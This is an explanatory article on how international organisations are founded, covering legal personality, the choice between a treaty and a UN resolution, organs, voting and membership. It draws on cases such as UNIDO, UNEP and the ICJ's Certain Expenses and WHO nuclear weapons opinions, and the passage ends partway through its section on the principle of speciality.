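# Founding statutes of international organisations: purpose, legal personality, membership and voting rules

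## What a founding statute is and what it contains

A founding statute is the document by which states create an international organisation. It sets out the organisation's purpose and legal standing, who may belong, who makes its decisions and how its rules can change. The Charter of the United Nations and the Constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO) are founding statutes. One of the newest is the agreement that states signed in Shanghai in July 2026 to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Founders have called such documents charters, constitutions, conventions, statutes and articles of agreement. The name has no legal effect, as the law professor August Reinisch noted in a 2023 report for the International Law Commission, the United Nations expert body that works on codifying international law. Most founding statutes are treaties. The UN General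 Assembly can also create a body by resolution, though such a body normally remains part of the United Nations.

### What counts as an international organisation

Lawyers broadly agree on what an international organisation is, but they have no single accepted definition. Article 2 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the responsibility of international organizations, with commentaries* (2011) gives a widely used one. It requires that the organisation be established by a treaty "or other instrument governed by international law" and have its own legal personality, which means that it holds rights and duties separately from its members. At least one member must be a state, but other entities may also be members. The Commission wrote this definition for rules on who is responsible when an organisation breaks international law, and cautioned that it was not meant for every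 purpose.

The words "other instrument" cover organisations founded without a treaty. Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela founded the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) through resolutions of a conference in Baghdad in September 1960. The founding instrument must still be governed by international law, which excludes private associations even when many governments take part in them. The World Conservation Union (IUCN) had more than 70 member states when the International Law Commission wrote its commentary, but it fell outside the definition because it was founded under national law. So did the Institut du Monde Arabe, which 20 states set up as a foundation under French law. States can turn such a body into an international organisation. The World Tourism Organization grew out of a non-governmental union under Swiss law and became an international organisation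 when states ratified a treaty to that effect.

Legal personality separates an organisation from a conference or a club. The G7 is a club: the leaders of seven large economies meet every year and issue joint statements, but they have no founding treaty and no common secretariat. If the seven fail to keep a promise, an injured party can complain only to the governments. An organisation can sign a contract, owe money and answer for its own mistakes. (How courts decide whether a body has this capacity is a matter for the clauses on legal status.)

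In 2023 the Commission's drafting committee kept both of the older requirements in its new definition of an international organisation and added a third, at least one organ able to express "a will distinct from that of its members" (Paparinskis, 2023, *Statement of the Chair of the Drafting Committee*). Some members objected that legal personality was enough, that "will" and "distinct" were unclear, and that the International Court of Justice had not mentioned any such organ in its 1949 opinion on the legal personality of the United Nations. Others replied that an organisation can act only through organs, and that its personality follows from its having a will of its own. The committee settled on a compromise text, which it presented as enriching the 2011 definition. Fife (2026), in *Statement of the Chair of the Drafting Committee*, described only one new definition in the guideline concerned,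 that of a "private party". The Commission adopted the full set of guidelines on first reading on 29 May 2026, according to the University of Vienna's *ILC Guidelines on settlement of dispute to which International Organizations are parties* (2026). The newer wording is more practical for drafters because they can write an organ into a text, whereas legal personality is a conclusion that lawyers reach about a body.

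It is not always clear whether a body is an international organisation. Many environmental treaties provide for a regular conference of their parties, and according to Reinisch's report for the International Law Commission, the difference between such arrangements and an organisation is often one of degree. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe has organs and the word "organization" in its name, but its participating states still disagree about whether it has legal personality. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) began as a forum for trade talks and only gradually became an organisation. The status of its successor, the World Trade Organization, is clear because Article VIII of its founding agreement expressly gives it legal personality.

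### A contract and a constitution

A founding statute is a contract in the sense that states negotiate it and accept obligations to one another. Once in force, it also works as a constitution because it creates a body with organs, staff and tasks. That body must keep working long after the negotiators have retired, on problems they did not foresee.

The International Court of Justice (1996) held that the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation apply to founding statutes, so a court starts with the words, read in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. But founding statutes are also "conventional and at the same time institutional" ("conventional" here means resting on agreement). The Court therefore held that other factors may deserve special attention: the nature of the organisation, the objectives its founders gave it, what it needs to perform its functions effectively,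 and its own practice.

The case that prompted this passage shows the limits of such a reading. The WHO's assembly had asked the Court whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach international law, including the WHO Constitution. The WHO is a specialised agency, an organisation linked to the United Nations by agreement, and such agencies may ask the Court only legal questions that arise within the scope of their activities. The judges determined that scope from the 22 functions in Article 2 of the WHO Constitution, the objective in Article 1 (the highest possible level of health for all peoples), the preamble and the organisation's practice. None of the functions mentioned legality. A generous reading of the list did allow the WHO to deal with the effects of nuclear weapons on health, and even to take preventive measures. But those effects would be the same whether or not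 the use of the weapons was lawful, so a ruling on lawfulness was not sufficiently connected to the WHO's work. The United Nations' *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* records that the Court found, by eleven votes to three, that it could not give the opinion.

This result rests on what the International Court of Justice called the "principle of speciality". Unlike a state, which has general competence, an organisation has only the powers that its founders gave it for a common purpose. It may also have implied powers, which the statute does not mention but the organisation needs to achieve its objectives. The judges did not think that a mandate for health implied a power to address the legality of nuclear weapons. An organisation's purpose can therefore supplement its listed functions, but it cannot change what kind of organisation it is.

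Practice can matter even more than purpose. The International Law Commission counts "established practice" among an organisation's rules, alongside the statute. It cites a comment from NATO that its members follow a fundamental internal rule, decision by consensus, that appears neither in its founding treaties nor in any formal rules.

It is less certain whether practice can change a statute. The International Law Commission (2018), in its conclusions on later practice and treaties, found no general recognition that parties can amend a treaty through their practice alone. The Commission had once proposed an article allowing this, but the states negotiating the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties removed it by 53 votes to 15, with 26 abstentions. Courts have nonetheless given practice great weight when the treaty founds an organisation. Article 27 of the UN Charter requires "the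 concurring votes of the permanent members" for important Security Council decisions. In its 1971 opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice accepted that a permanent member's abstention does not block a decision, because the Council had long proceeded on that basis. The Court treated this as an interpretation of the Charter, not a change to it. A drafter should probably not rely on that distinction, since the Commission itself accepts that interpretation and amendment are sometimes impossible to tell apart.

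### The usual clauses

Most founding statutes cover the same ground in roughly the same order, although some merge two parts or leave one out.

| Part | What the founders settle in it |
|---|---|
| Preamble | Why they are creating the organisation, in general terms that help later readers to interpret the rest. |
| Purposes | The end that the organisation serves, which also limits its powers. |
| Functions | The particular things that it may do to reach that end. |
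| Membership | Which states or other entities may join, and who admits them. |
| Organs | Which standing parts the organisation has, who sits in each and what each may do. |
| Voting | How many votes each member has, and what majority each kind of decision needs. |
| Finance | Who approves the budget, how members share the cost and what follows if one does not pay. |
| Legal status | What the organisation may do in its own name, and what immunity it has from national courts. |
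| Settlement of disputes | Who rules when members disagree about what the statute means. |
| Amendment | Who can change the text, and whether a change binds members that opposed it. |
| Withdrawal | Whether a member may leave, after how much notice and with what debts. |
| Entry into force | How many states, and sometimes which ones, must ratify before the statute takes effect. |

Drafters tend to negotiate these parts separately, often in different working groups, but a choice in one changes the effect of another. Suppose 30 states found an organisation and require a two-thirds majority, or 20 votes, for major decisions. If 30 more states later join under the membership clause, the same voting rule requires 40 votes, and the founders can no longer pass a major decision on their own, even if they all agree.

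### The three usual organs

The organs clause normally creates three main organs. Every member has a seat in the plenary, which usually sets general policy and adopts the budget. The council takes decisions between plenary meetings and in most organisations has a limited number of seats. The secretariat consists of the staff and their head, who serve the organisation rather than their home governments. Many organisations also have expert committees or tribunals, whose members sit as individuals.

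Drafters choose how much of this to put in the statute. The International Law Commission contrasts the North Atlantic Treaty with the Charter of the Organization of American States. The North Atlantic Treaty creates a single organ, the Council, and lets it set up whatever subsidiary bodies it needs, while the Charter lists eight kinds of organ. A short list is easier to adapt, and it lets whoever controls the one named organ design the rest.

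### From signature to entry into force

A finished text is not yet binding. The negotiating states must first adopt it, which fixes its form and content. They may do this by voting, initialling or signing, according to the glossary of South Africa's foreign ministry, DIRCO.

The next step is signature, which does not commit a state to the treaty's obligations if the treaty requires ratification. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* describes signature as a way to authenticate the text and express willingness to continue the treaty-making process. Signature also qualifies the state to ratify later, and it immediately obliges the state to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

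Ratification is the step by which a signatory formally agrees to be bound by the treaty. In many countries parliament has to approve first, so years can pass between signing and ratification, and some signatories never ratify. Some states use "acceptance" or "approval" instead, where their constitutions do not require the head of state to ratify. The legal effect is the same, according to the World Intellectual Property Organization's *Treaty Terminology Glossary*.

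A state that did not sign a treaty can usually still join by accession. The Samoa Ombudsman's *NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions* (2022) defines accession as having the same legal effect as ratification, but without a prior signature. Treaties are often open for signature only for a set period, so states that join later normally do so by accession.

A treaty enters into force when it begins to bind the states that have ratified or acceded to it. The WHO Constitution opened for signature on 22 July 1946 and entered into force on 7 April 1948. States can agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, as some did with the GATT from 1 January 1948.

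### Settling conflicts in advance

Each clause is meant to settle a conflict that members would otherwise have later. Large contributors want votes in proportion to what they pay, while small states want equal votes. A government that fears being outvoted wants a high majority for amendments, while one that expects the problem the organisation addresses to change wants a low one. The drafter has to get these conflicts settled while all sides still want the organisation to exist. If the statute omits a point or is unclear about it, members will argue about it later, when each knows which answer favours it.

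Practice sometimes fills a gap in a statute without much harm, as with consensus in NATO. A court sometimes fills it, as in the WHO case, but only if somebody has the right to ask one. Two examples from the International Law Commission show what can happen when neither does. Both come from treaty conferences, not organisations, but the same gap in a statute would cause the same difficulty.

The Basel Convention on hazardous waste requires three quarters of the parties to accept an amendment before it enters into force. The text is unclear about whether this means three quarters of the parties when the amendment was adopted or three quarters of the current parties. If the convention had 80 parties at adoption and 160 later, the threshold would be either 60 or 120. The UN's lawyers favoured using the current number, as they usually do when a treaty is unclear. In 2011 the parties decided by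 consensus to use the number at adoption, and Japan stated for the record that it accepted this reading for that instance only.

The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity never agreed what majority a substantive decision should need, so they left that voting rule unadopted and worked by consensus. At their 2002 meeting, Australia formally objected to guiding principles on invasive species. The president closed the debate and, citing established practice, declared the decision adopted without a vote. Australia protested that consensus means adoption without formal objection, and a footnote to the decision records its protest.

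## Choosing how to create the body: treaty, General Assembly resolution or a looser arrangement

Founders choose a legal route before they draft any clauses, and the route limits what the clauses can achieve. The two main routes are a treaty and a resolution of the UN General Assembly. States can also cooperate without creating an organisation, for example through a treaty whose parties meet from time to time or a partnership inside an existing UN body.

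The main difference between a treaty and a General Assembly resolution is consent. A treaty binds only the states that ratify it, so a government that dislikes the project can stay out. A resolution needs no ratification, so once the Assembly adopts it, the new body exists for every UN member, including any that voted against it. Resolutions are fast and universal because they don't need each state's consent, but this is also why the bodies they create have so little power over states.

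### What the General Assembly can create

Article 7(2) of the UN Charter allows the United Nations to set up subsidiary organs. Article 22 lets the General Assembly establish those it considers "necessary for the performance of its functions". Under Article 18, most Assembly decisions need a simple majority of the members present and voting, but important questions, including the budget, need two thirds.

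Creating a body by General Assembly resolution can take months. The UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD) first met as a single conference from March to June 1964, and the Assembly made it permanent on 30 December. The Stockholm conference on the environment ended in June 1972, and the Assembly created the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) on 15 December.

Article 22 also limits the powers of a body created by resolution. On most subjects the Assembly can only make recommendations to states, and it cannot give a subsidiary body powers over states that it lacks itself. If the Assembly created an inspectorate, its inspectors could enter a country's facilities only with that country's permission. The Assembly has more authority over the UN's internal affairs. In 1954 the International Court of Justice held that the Assembly had validly created a staff tribunal and had to honour its awards.

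A body of this kind has no separate members either. States do not join UNICEF, the UN children's fund, but another UN organ elects some of them to its board. UNCTAD's founding resolution does use the term "members", but defines them as all states that belong to the United Nations, a specialised agency or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). UNCTAD's *Basic Documents* (1995) listed 188 of them, including Switzerland and the Holy See, neither of which was then a UN member.

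A state cannot withdraw from a body it never joined. In January 2026 the United States announced that it was leaving UNCTAD and dozens of other bodies. The White House said that, for UN bodies, this meant ending participation and funding as far as the law allowed. The announcement did not release the country from its share of the UN's regular budget, which pays for UNCTAD.

### What three founding resolutions say

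The resolutions that founded UNICEF, UNCTAD and UNEP all dealt with purpose, seats, the choice of a head and funding, but in quite different ways.

UNICEF's purpose changed considerably without a treaty amendment. The UN General Assembly's *Establishment of an International Children's Emergency Fund* (1946) created a fund for children in countries that had been "victims of aggression". In *Continuing needs of children* (1950), the Assembly turned the fund towards the needs of children in developing countries and promised to review it after three years, with the aim of making it permanent. During the Assembly debate, the United States objected to an "Emergency Fund" for needs that did not come from emergencies and saw "flagrant contradictions" in the text, but the change went ahead. In 1953 the Assembly extended the mandate indefinitely and renamed the body the United Nations Children's Fund,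 according to the UN System Chief Executives Board's *United Nations Children's Fund*.

The 1964 resolution gave UNCTAD the wider purpose of promoting trade, especially where it would speed up development, and formulating principles and policies on trade. UNCTAD could also start negotiations on new treaties, but only in cooperation with the competent UN organs and without duplicating their work. UNEP's resolution concentrated on coordination, making the governing council responsible for promoting cooperation on the environment, recommending policies and guiding the environmental work of the whole UN system.

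The General Assembly named UNICEF's first 25 board members in the founding resolution. According to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Structure and Functions*, the board now has 36 members, whom the UN's Economic and Social Council elects for three-year terms, with seats allocated by region. For UNEP, the Assembly elected a council of 58 states, with a fixed number from each region.

UNCTAD has a plenary, the Conference, and a smaller Trade and Development Board that acts between the Conference's sessions. The Board began with 55 elected states. The General Assembly later amended the rules to enlarge the Board, and then to open it to any member that asked in writing to join. By 1995, 140 states had done so. Other members could speak on matters of particular concern to them but could not vote.

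In all three bodies, the UN Secretary-General has a large say in who becomes head, and the governing body cannot make the choice itself. The Secretary-General appoints UNICEF's executive director after consulting the board (UNICEF, 2018). The Secretary-General also appoints UNCTAD's head, but the General Assembly must confirm the appointment. The Assembly elects UNEP's executive director, but only on the Secretary-General's nomination.

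UNICEF, UNCTAD and UNEP differ more in how they are funded. UNICEF began with voluntary contributions and assets left over from the UN's post-war relief agency, and it still relies on voluntary contributions. The UN's regular budget, to which every UN member must contribute, covers UNCTAD's expenses, and states outside the UN that take part in UNCTAD pay an assessed share. For UNEP, the regular budget pays for the council and a small core secretariat, while a voluntary Environment Fund pays for most of the programme.

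UNICEF can raise and spend money without waiting for the Assembly's budget committee, but its donors can stop giving at any time. UNCTAD has a steadier income but less control over it. In 1992 its members had to ask the UN Secretary-General to consider giving it more freedom in budgetary, financial and administrative matters, because its secretariat is part of the UN Secretariat.

The UNCTAD resolution also protects countries that expect to lose votes. Each state has one vote, so developing countries could outvote the large trading states. Ten members of the Conference, or five members of the Board, can therefore suspend a vote on a proposal that would substantially affect the economic or financial interests of particular countries. A small committee, which is not allowed to vote, then looks for agreement and reports back. If it finds none, the vote can go ahead.

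The resolution does not protect UNCTAD from the Assembly, which merely "expresses its intention" to seek the Conference's advice before it changes the fundamental provisions. Abolishing such a body is just as simple in law. In July 2010 the Assembly used a single resolution to dissolve UNIFEM, the UN's development fund for women, and move its work to a new body, UN Women.

### UNEP's change from 58 seats to universal membership

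For years, several governments, including France and Germany, wanted to turn UNEP into a specialised agency with its own treaty. They argued that a 58-seat council under the Assembly lacked the standing to lead on the environment. The United States and others opposed a new agency. At the Rio+20 conference in June 2012, governments agreed on a smaller reform, under which every UN member would sit on UNEP's council and UNEP would receive more money from the UN's regular budget.

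The General Assembly adopted the change in December 2012. The enlarged council met in February 2013, and in March the General Assembly renamed it the UN Environment Assembly. The reform took about nine months, and no parliament had to ratify it.

The reform did not change UNEP's legal position. The Environment Assembly still cannot bind states, and most of UNEP's money is still voluntary. Universal membership resolved the complaint that 58 governments were speaking for everyone else, but a plenary of 193 is harder to convene and negotiates more slowly than a council of 58. Founders who expect to want universal membership later can get it easily by this route, as long as they do not also need new powers.

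### UNIDO, which used both routes

The UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) is the best case for comparing a resolution with a treaty, because it has operated under both. Developing countries wanted an agency for industry, while many industrial countries doubted that another agency was necessary. The General Assembly compromised in resolution 2152 (XXI) of November 1966, which made UNIDO an "autonomous organization" within the United Nations but also an organ of the Assembly.

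UNIDO's autonomy was modest. The General Assembly elected the 45 states on its board, and the Secretary-General appointed its executive director, subject to the Assembly's confirmation. The UN's regular budget paid for administration and research, and voluntary contributions paid for projects in the field.

In March 1975 a UNIDO conference in Lima called for the organisation to become a specialised agency, and the General Assembly endorsed the idea that September. Negotiators adopted a constitution in April 1979, but it did not enter into force until June 1985, partly because at least 80 ratifying states first had to agree among themselves that it should. UNIDO became a specialised agency that December, more than ten years after the Lima conference and 19 years after its founding resolution. It kept working under that resolution in the meantime.

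| | Under the 1966 resolution | Under the 1979 constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | No separate membership; UN members took part as such | States that join the constitution |
| Board | 45 states, elected by the UN General Assembly | 53 states, elected by UNIDO's own General Conference |
| Head | UN Secretary-General appoints, Assembly confirms | General Conference appoints, on the Board's recommendation |
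| Core budget | Part of the UN's regular budget | UNIDO's own budget, from assessed contributions |
| Field projects | Mainly voluntary contributions | Mainly voluntary contributions |

The treaty made UNIDO independent of the Assembly but left it relying more on its own members, which could now leave it without leaving the United Nations. Canada did so at the end of 1993 and the United States at the end of 1996. The United States had been liable for a quarter of the regular budget, the most the constitution allows for one member. Under the 1966 resolution, neither country could have stopped paying for UNIDO's core costs by withdrawing from UNIDO alone.

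The treaty also added very little to UNIDO's power over states. Members owe their dues and some general cooperation, but the organisation cannot tell them how to run their industries. Founders can use a treaty to create binding powers, but they have to write those powers into the text, and UNIDO's founders did not want to.

### Linking a new organisation to the United Nations

A treaty-based organisation starts outside the United Nations, even if all its members are also UN members. It needs a relationship agreement with the UN to become a specialised agency. Article 57 of the UN Charter provides for such links with intergovernmental organisations that have wide responsibilities in fields such as economics, health and education. Under Article 63, the Economic and Social Council negotiates the terms and the General Assembly approves them.

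These agreements usually let each side attend the other's meetings and propose agenda items. They provide for exchanges of information and common rules on staff, and may commit the agency to consider UN recommendations. In many of them, the Assembly also authorises the agency to ask the International Court of Justice for advisory opinions, which is how the WHO could submit its question on nuclear weapons. The agency keeps control of its money, since under Article 17(3) of the Charter the Assembly examines the administrative budgets of specialised agencies but can only make recommendations about them.

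An organisation can have formal ties with the United Nations without becoming a specialised agency. The IAEA has a relationship agreement from 1957 that does not rest on Articles 57 and 63 of the UN Charter. It reports every year to the General Assembly and, where appropriate, to the Security Council, which suits an organisation whose inspectors may find a threat to peace. The World Trade Organization has only an exchange of letters with the United Nations. Drafters can leave the choice open by including a clause naming the organ that may conclude a relationship agreement. Negotiating the agreement takes time, and the United Nations may want changes.

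### A treaty without an organisation

States that want binding rules but no new bureaucracy can conclude a treaty that provides for a conference of its parties and borrow a secretariat from an existing organisation. The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 European states that works on human rights, used this model for its convention on artificial intelligence. Its ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024), and it opened for signature that September.

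The convention places duties directly on states. Each party must take measures to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, have a system for assessing risks, and report to the conference of the parties within two years and periodically after that. The exceptions are wide. National defence falls outside the convention, parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and each may choose how it deals with private companies.

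The treaty's institutional provisions are limited. The parties meet to exchange information, discuss problems and recommend how to interpret the text. The Council of Europe's Secretary General convenes them, and Council of Europe staff assist them. Parties from outside the Council of Europe pay towards the costs.

This saves money, but it gives the host's member governments a privileged position. Under Article 28 of the convention, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), the Committee of Ministers, where only Council of Europe members vote, must first approve any amendment. Every party must then accept the amendment before it takes effect. If Japan became a party, it could therefore refuse an amendment, but it would have no vote in the Committee. A state that did not help to negotiate the convention can accede only if it is invited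 and every existing party consents.

The convention does not create a new organisation, yet it is still not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the European Union's ratification on 15 May 2026, but the EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards the three. In October 2026 the Treaty Database's entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, and no ratification except the EU's.

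### Using organisations that already exist

When founders mainly need people to work together, a host organisation can provide the legal entity. For example, UN-Habitat, the UN's programme for cities and housing, hosts the Global Water Operators' Partnerships Alliance (GWOPA), which helps water and sanitation utilities learn from one another. A UN advisory board proposed such a mechanism in 2006, and the alliance started in January 2009.

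The *Global Water Operators' Partnerships Alliance Charter* (2022), in a version drawn up for members to endorse, looks much like a founding statute, with provisions for an assembly, a steering committee and a secretariat. Utilities, trade unions, charities, development banks and governments can all become voting members, which would be unusual in a treaty-based organisation. Fourteen of the steering committee's 24 elected seats go to public utilities.

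As host, however, UN-Habitat has the final say on most important matters. It employs the staff and manages the money under UN rules, and its executive director chairs the steering committee. The assembly adopts its decisions "in an advisory capacity", and UN-Habitat accepts no liability for what the assembly or the committees do. The secretariat has also moved from Nairobi to Barcelona and then to Bonn, as successive host countries won the bidding. A partnership like this can start without any state's formal consent and can admit whoever does the practical work, but it has little protection if the host changes its priorities.

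The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a specialised agency, and UNEP set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to assess research on climate change for governments. They did so through decisions of their own governing bodies, and the General Assembly endorsed the panel that December. Any member state of the United Nations or the WMO can take part. The WMO and UNEP provide the secretariat's senior staff, and voluntary contributions to a trust fund pay for most of the work.

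The panel has more autonomy than GWOPA, since its member governments adopt its procedures, elect its chair and approve its reports. Having two parent organisations also makes it harder for either one to redirect the work alone. The panel cannot require any government to cut emissions, or even to supply data. This lack of legal power seems to be a small handicap for a body that produces knowledge. Its assessments have become the standard reference in climate negotiations, whose binding rules come from separate treaties.

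### Turning a private association into an organisation

An association can do international work for decades before it has a treaty. In 1957, lighthouse authorities founded what became the International Association of Marine Aids to Navigation and Lighthouse Authorities (IALA), which developed common standards for buoys, lights and other aids to shipping. The convention that made it an intergovernmental organisation opened for signature in Paris in January 2021. It needed 30 ratifications or accessions and entered into force in August 2024.

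The convention, published in Japanese by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *国際航路標識機関条約*, had to turn a mixed membership into one led by states. Only member states vote. Territories can become associate members, and so can national members of the old association whose states have not yet joined the treaty. Equipment makers and scientific bodies can be affiliate members. Affiliates may attend the assembly, and a council member may invite them to council meetings as technical advisers.

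The new organisation gained legal personality under international law, and its member states promised not to influence its staff. The convention describes it as consultative and technical. Its standards remain voluntary, and it gained no power over navigation. Its immunities are not automatic, and it agrees their extent with each member state. All member states pay the same contribution. The assembly can vote to end the convention after at least six months' notice, and the vote is followed by twelve months to wind up the organisation.

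Unlike most new organisations, IALA had standards, staff and working habits before the negotiations began, so states could judge it by its record. This route is therefore open only to an association that governments already trust, and it still takes years.

### Resolution first or treaty first

The best argument for starting with a resolution is speed. If the problem is urgent, a weak body next year may be more useful than a strong one in ten years. The weaker body can collect information, train staff and show sceptical governments what it does. It also includes states that would not ratify a treaty at the outset. The General Assembly took this route for its scientific panel on AI, whereas the founders of WAICO chose a treaty.

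A counterargument is that a provisional body can reduce the pressure on governments to build anything stronger. UNCTAD's founding resolution noted a "widespread desire among developing countries for a comprehensive trade organization" and told the Conference to study the question. When states created a trade organisation in 1995, they built it on the GATT and left UNCTAD as it was. But this example is limited evidence, because the large trading states preferred the GATT throughout, and a demand for a treaty in 1964 might have produced nothing. UNIDO shows that a provisional body can be converted into a treaty-based one, but that this takes a long campaign.

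The argument for insisting on a treaty is that states must consent in a binding text before a body can inspect facilities against a government's wishes, collect dues from its members or give rulings that they have to follow. A treaty also lets members choose the body's head and control its budget without the UN General Assembly. Governments are most willing to accept such terms when a problem has just alarmed them, so a drafter who waits may lose the chance.

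However, the states that matter most may never ratify a treaty, and its rules do not bind states that stay outside it. The AI convention had one ratification two years after it opened for signature. Negotiators may also weaken the text to attract more states. The UNIDO and IALA treaties took years to complete and gave the organisations almost no power over their members' policies. In a field that changes quickly, a detailed treaty can be out of date before it enters into force.

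The choice depends mostly on what the body has to do. If it only studies, advises or brings people together, a treaty adds little apart from independence, and a resolution is usually the better way to start. If it needs powers that states could resist, it needs a treaty. Founders can also combine the two. UNEP cannot bind anyone, but it provides the secretariat for treaties that do, including the Basel Convention. A founding resolution can also open treaty negotiations and set a date for a draft, which is a firmer commitment than UNCTAD's instruction to study the matter.

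| Route | Time needed | Power over states | Money | Autonomy | Who takes part | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution (UNICEF, UNCTAD, UNEP) | Often months | Recommendations only | UN regular budget, voluntary contributions or both | Limited; UN staff rules apply and the Secretary-General appoints or nominates the head | All UN members, directly or through elected seats | Another resolution |
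| Treaty-based organisation (UNIDO since 1985) | Years; over ten for UNIDO | Whatever members accept in the treaty | Assessed and voluntary contributions | High; own organs, head and budget | Only states that join | Members agree to end it, or leave |
| Treaty with a conference of the parties (AI convention) | Years; not in force by October 2026 | Binding duties, but no strong organ to supervise them | Host organisation, plus payments from outside parties | Low | Only states and the EU, once they become parties | Parties can leave on about three months' notice |
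| Hosted partnership (GWOPA) | About three years from proposal to launch | None | Voluntary contributions through the host | Low | Utilities, charities, unions, banks and governments | The host can stop hosting it |
| Creation by two organisations (IPCC) | About a year | None | Parent organisations and a voluntary trust fund | Moderate; own procedures and elected chair | All member states of either parent | Decisions of the parents |
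| Conversion of an association (IALA) | Over three years from signature to entry into force | Dues, but only voluntary standards | Equal contributions from states, and fees from other members | High | States vote; territories and companies can attend | Assembly vote, effective after twelve months |

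## Writing the purpose clause and the list of functions

One of the first clauses the founders write states the organisation's purpose. Better health is a purpose, for example, while publishing statistics and inspecting factories are functions that might serve it. Staff can justify an activity by pointing to the list of functions. If the list omits the activity, they have to argue that the purpose covers it, and a government that objects will reply that the founders left it out deliberately. The broader the purpose and the shorter the list, the more of the organisation's work depends on who wins that argument.

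### How four statutes divide purposes from functions

The statutes of the United Nations, the WHO, the IAEA and CERN (the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva) address this gap differently. The table compares Articles 1 and 2 of the United Nations Charter, Articles 1 and 2 of the WHO's *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946), Articles II and III of the IAEA Statute, and Article II of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953).

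| | Purpose | Functions | Express limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN | Four purposes: peace and security, friendly relations, cooperation on economic, social and humanitarian problems and human rights, and a centre where states harmonise their actions | No single list; later chapters give powers to each organ | No intervention in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except for enforcement measures |
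| WHO | One objective: the highest possible level of health for all peoples | 22 functions, the last a general power to take necessary action | Direct help to governments needs their request or acceptance |
| IAEA | Two objectives: to spread the benefits of atomic energy, and to keep the agency's assistance out of military use | Seven authorised activities, with rules on how to carry them out | Respect for states' sovereign rights; no conditions on assistance that conflict with the Statute |
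| CERN | Collaboration among European states in pure nuclear research | A closed list: laboratories and scientific cooperation | No work for military requirements; results must be public |

The UN Charter gives powers to individual organs, so arguments about it are more often about which organ may act than about whether the United Nations may act at all.

The WHO's objective is broad because the preamble defines health as complete physical, mental and social well-being. The list of functions is equally broad, ranging from eradicating epidemics to improving housing and recreation.

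The WHO Constitution also shows why a function needs a matching power. One of the 22 functions is to propose conventions and regulations. On its own, this would be little more than a right to make suggestions, but Articles 19 to 22 let the assembly adopt them and set out how they bind members. A convention needs a two-thirds vote and binds only the members that accept it, but every member must take action on acceptance within 18 months and give reasons if it has not accepted by then. Regulations on five subjects, including quarantine and the safety of medicines, bind every member that does not opt out in time. By the end of 2025 the assembly had adopted only two conventions, on tobacco in 2003 and on pandemics in 2025.

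### Implied powers: the *Certain Expenses* opinion

No list of functions covers everything, so courts accept that organisations have some implied powers. In its 1949 Reparation opinion, on the UN's legal personality, the International Court of Justice held that the UN has the powers that are "essential to the performance of its duties". The Court went further in its 1962 opinion on peacekeeping expenses that some members had refused to pay.

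In November 1956, during the Suez crisis, the General Assembly sent a force to the Middle East to supervise a ceasefire. In July 1960 the Security Council authorised a second operation, in the Congo, after an appeal from the Congolese government. The Assembly divided the costs among all members, but many did not pay. *Dissenting Opinion of President Winiarski* (1962) reports that at the end of 1961, 35 members had paid their share of the Congo costs for the second half of 1960 and 64 had not. For the first ten months of 1961, 21 had paid and 78 had not.

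The Assembly asked the Court whether these costs were "expenses of the Organization", which Article 17(2) of the Charter obliges members to bear. Governments that objected argued that only the Security Council could take action to keep the peace. They said the Assembly could only make recommendations in this field, and that a recommendation could not oblige members to pay.

In *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), the International Court of Justice rejected these arguments by nine votes to five. It first noted that Article 17 refers to the UN's "budget" and "expenses" without qualification, whereas the drafters wrote "administrative budgets" when they dealt with specialised agencies. The Security Council's responsibility for peace is "primary", which the judges took to mean that it is not exclusive. Only the Council can order coercion against a state, but neither operation involved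 such coercion. The force in the Middle East, for example, entered Egypt with the government's consent.

The judges then tested the spending against the UN's purposes. Money spent on anything outside those purposes could not be an expense of the organisation. But if an action was "appropriate for the fulfilment of one of the stated purposes", they would presume it was within the UN's powers. Even if the wrong organ had taken the decision, the mistake would be internal, and the UN might still owe the money. Because the founders had declined to give any court the last word on the Charter's meaning, each organ had to judge its own powers, at least initially.

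"Appropriate" is an easier standard to meet than "essential", and the presumption puts the burden of proof on the objector. When purposes are as wide as those in Article 1 of the Charter, few actions would fail the test.

Winiarski, the Court's president, thought this was the flaw in the majority's reasoning. He argued that the Charter's purposes were so wide that they were indefinite, and that pursuing one of them did not make an action lawful. He thought the founders had preferred to lose the chance of useful action rather than upset the balance between the organs, and gave the Security Council's voting rules as an example. He also could not see how a recommendation that left states free not to take part could create an obligation to pay.

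The General Assembly accepted the majority's opinion in December 1962, but the Soviet Union and France still refused to pay. Under Article 19 of the Charter, a member that owes two years' dues loses its vote in the Assembly. To avoid a confrontation over this rule, the Assembly held almost all of its 1964 session without formal votes, and in August 1965 the United States stopped insisting that the rule be applied. An implied power may be legally valid but hard to enforce against large members. If founders expect a function to be expensive or contested, they should write it into the statute.

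### Speciality: the WHO's question about nuclear weapons

The principle of speciality limits implied powers. It was the main reason the Court declined in 1996 to tell the WHO whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful.

When the WHO's assembly adopted the question in May 1993, it relied on four of the organisation's functions, including the general power to take "all necessary action" to attain its objective. The assembly's main argument was that no health service could cope with a nuclear attack, so prevention was the only real treatment, and prevention required clarity about the law.

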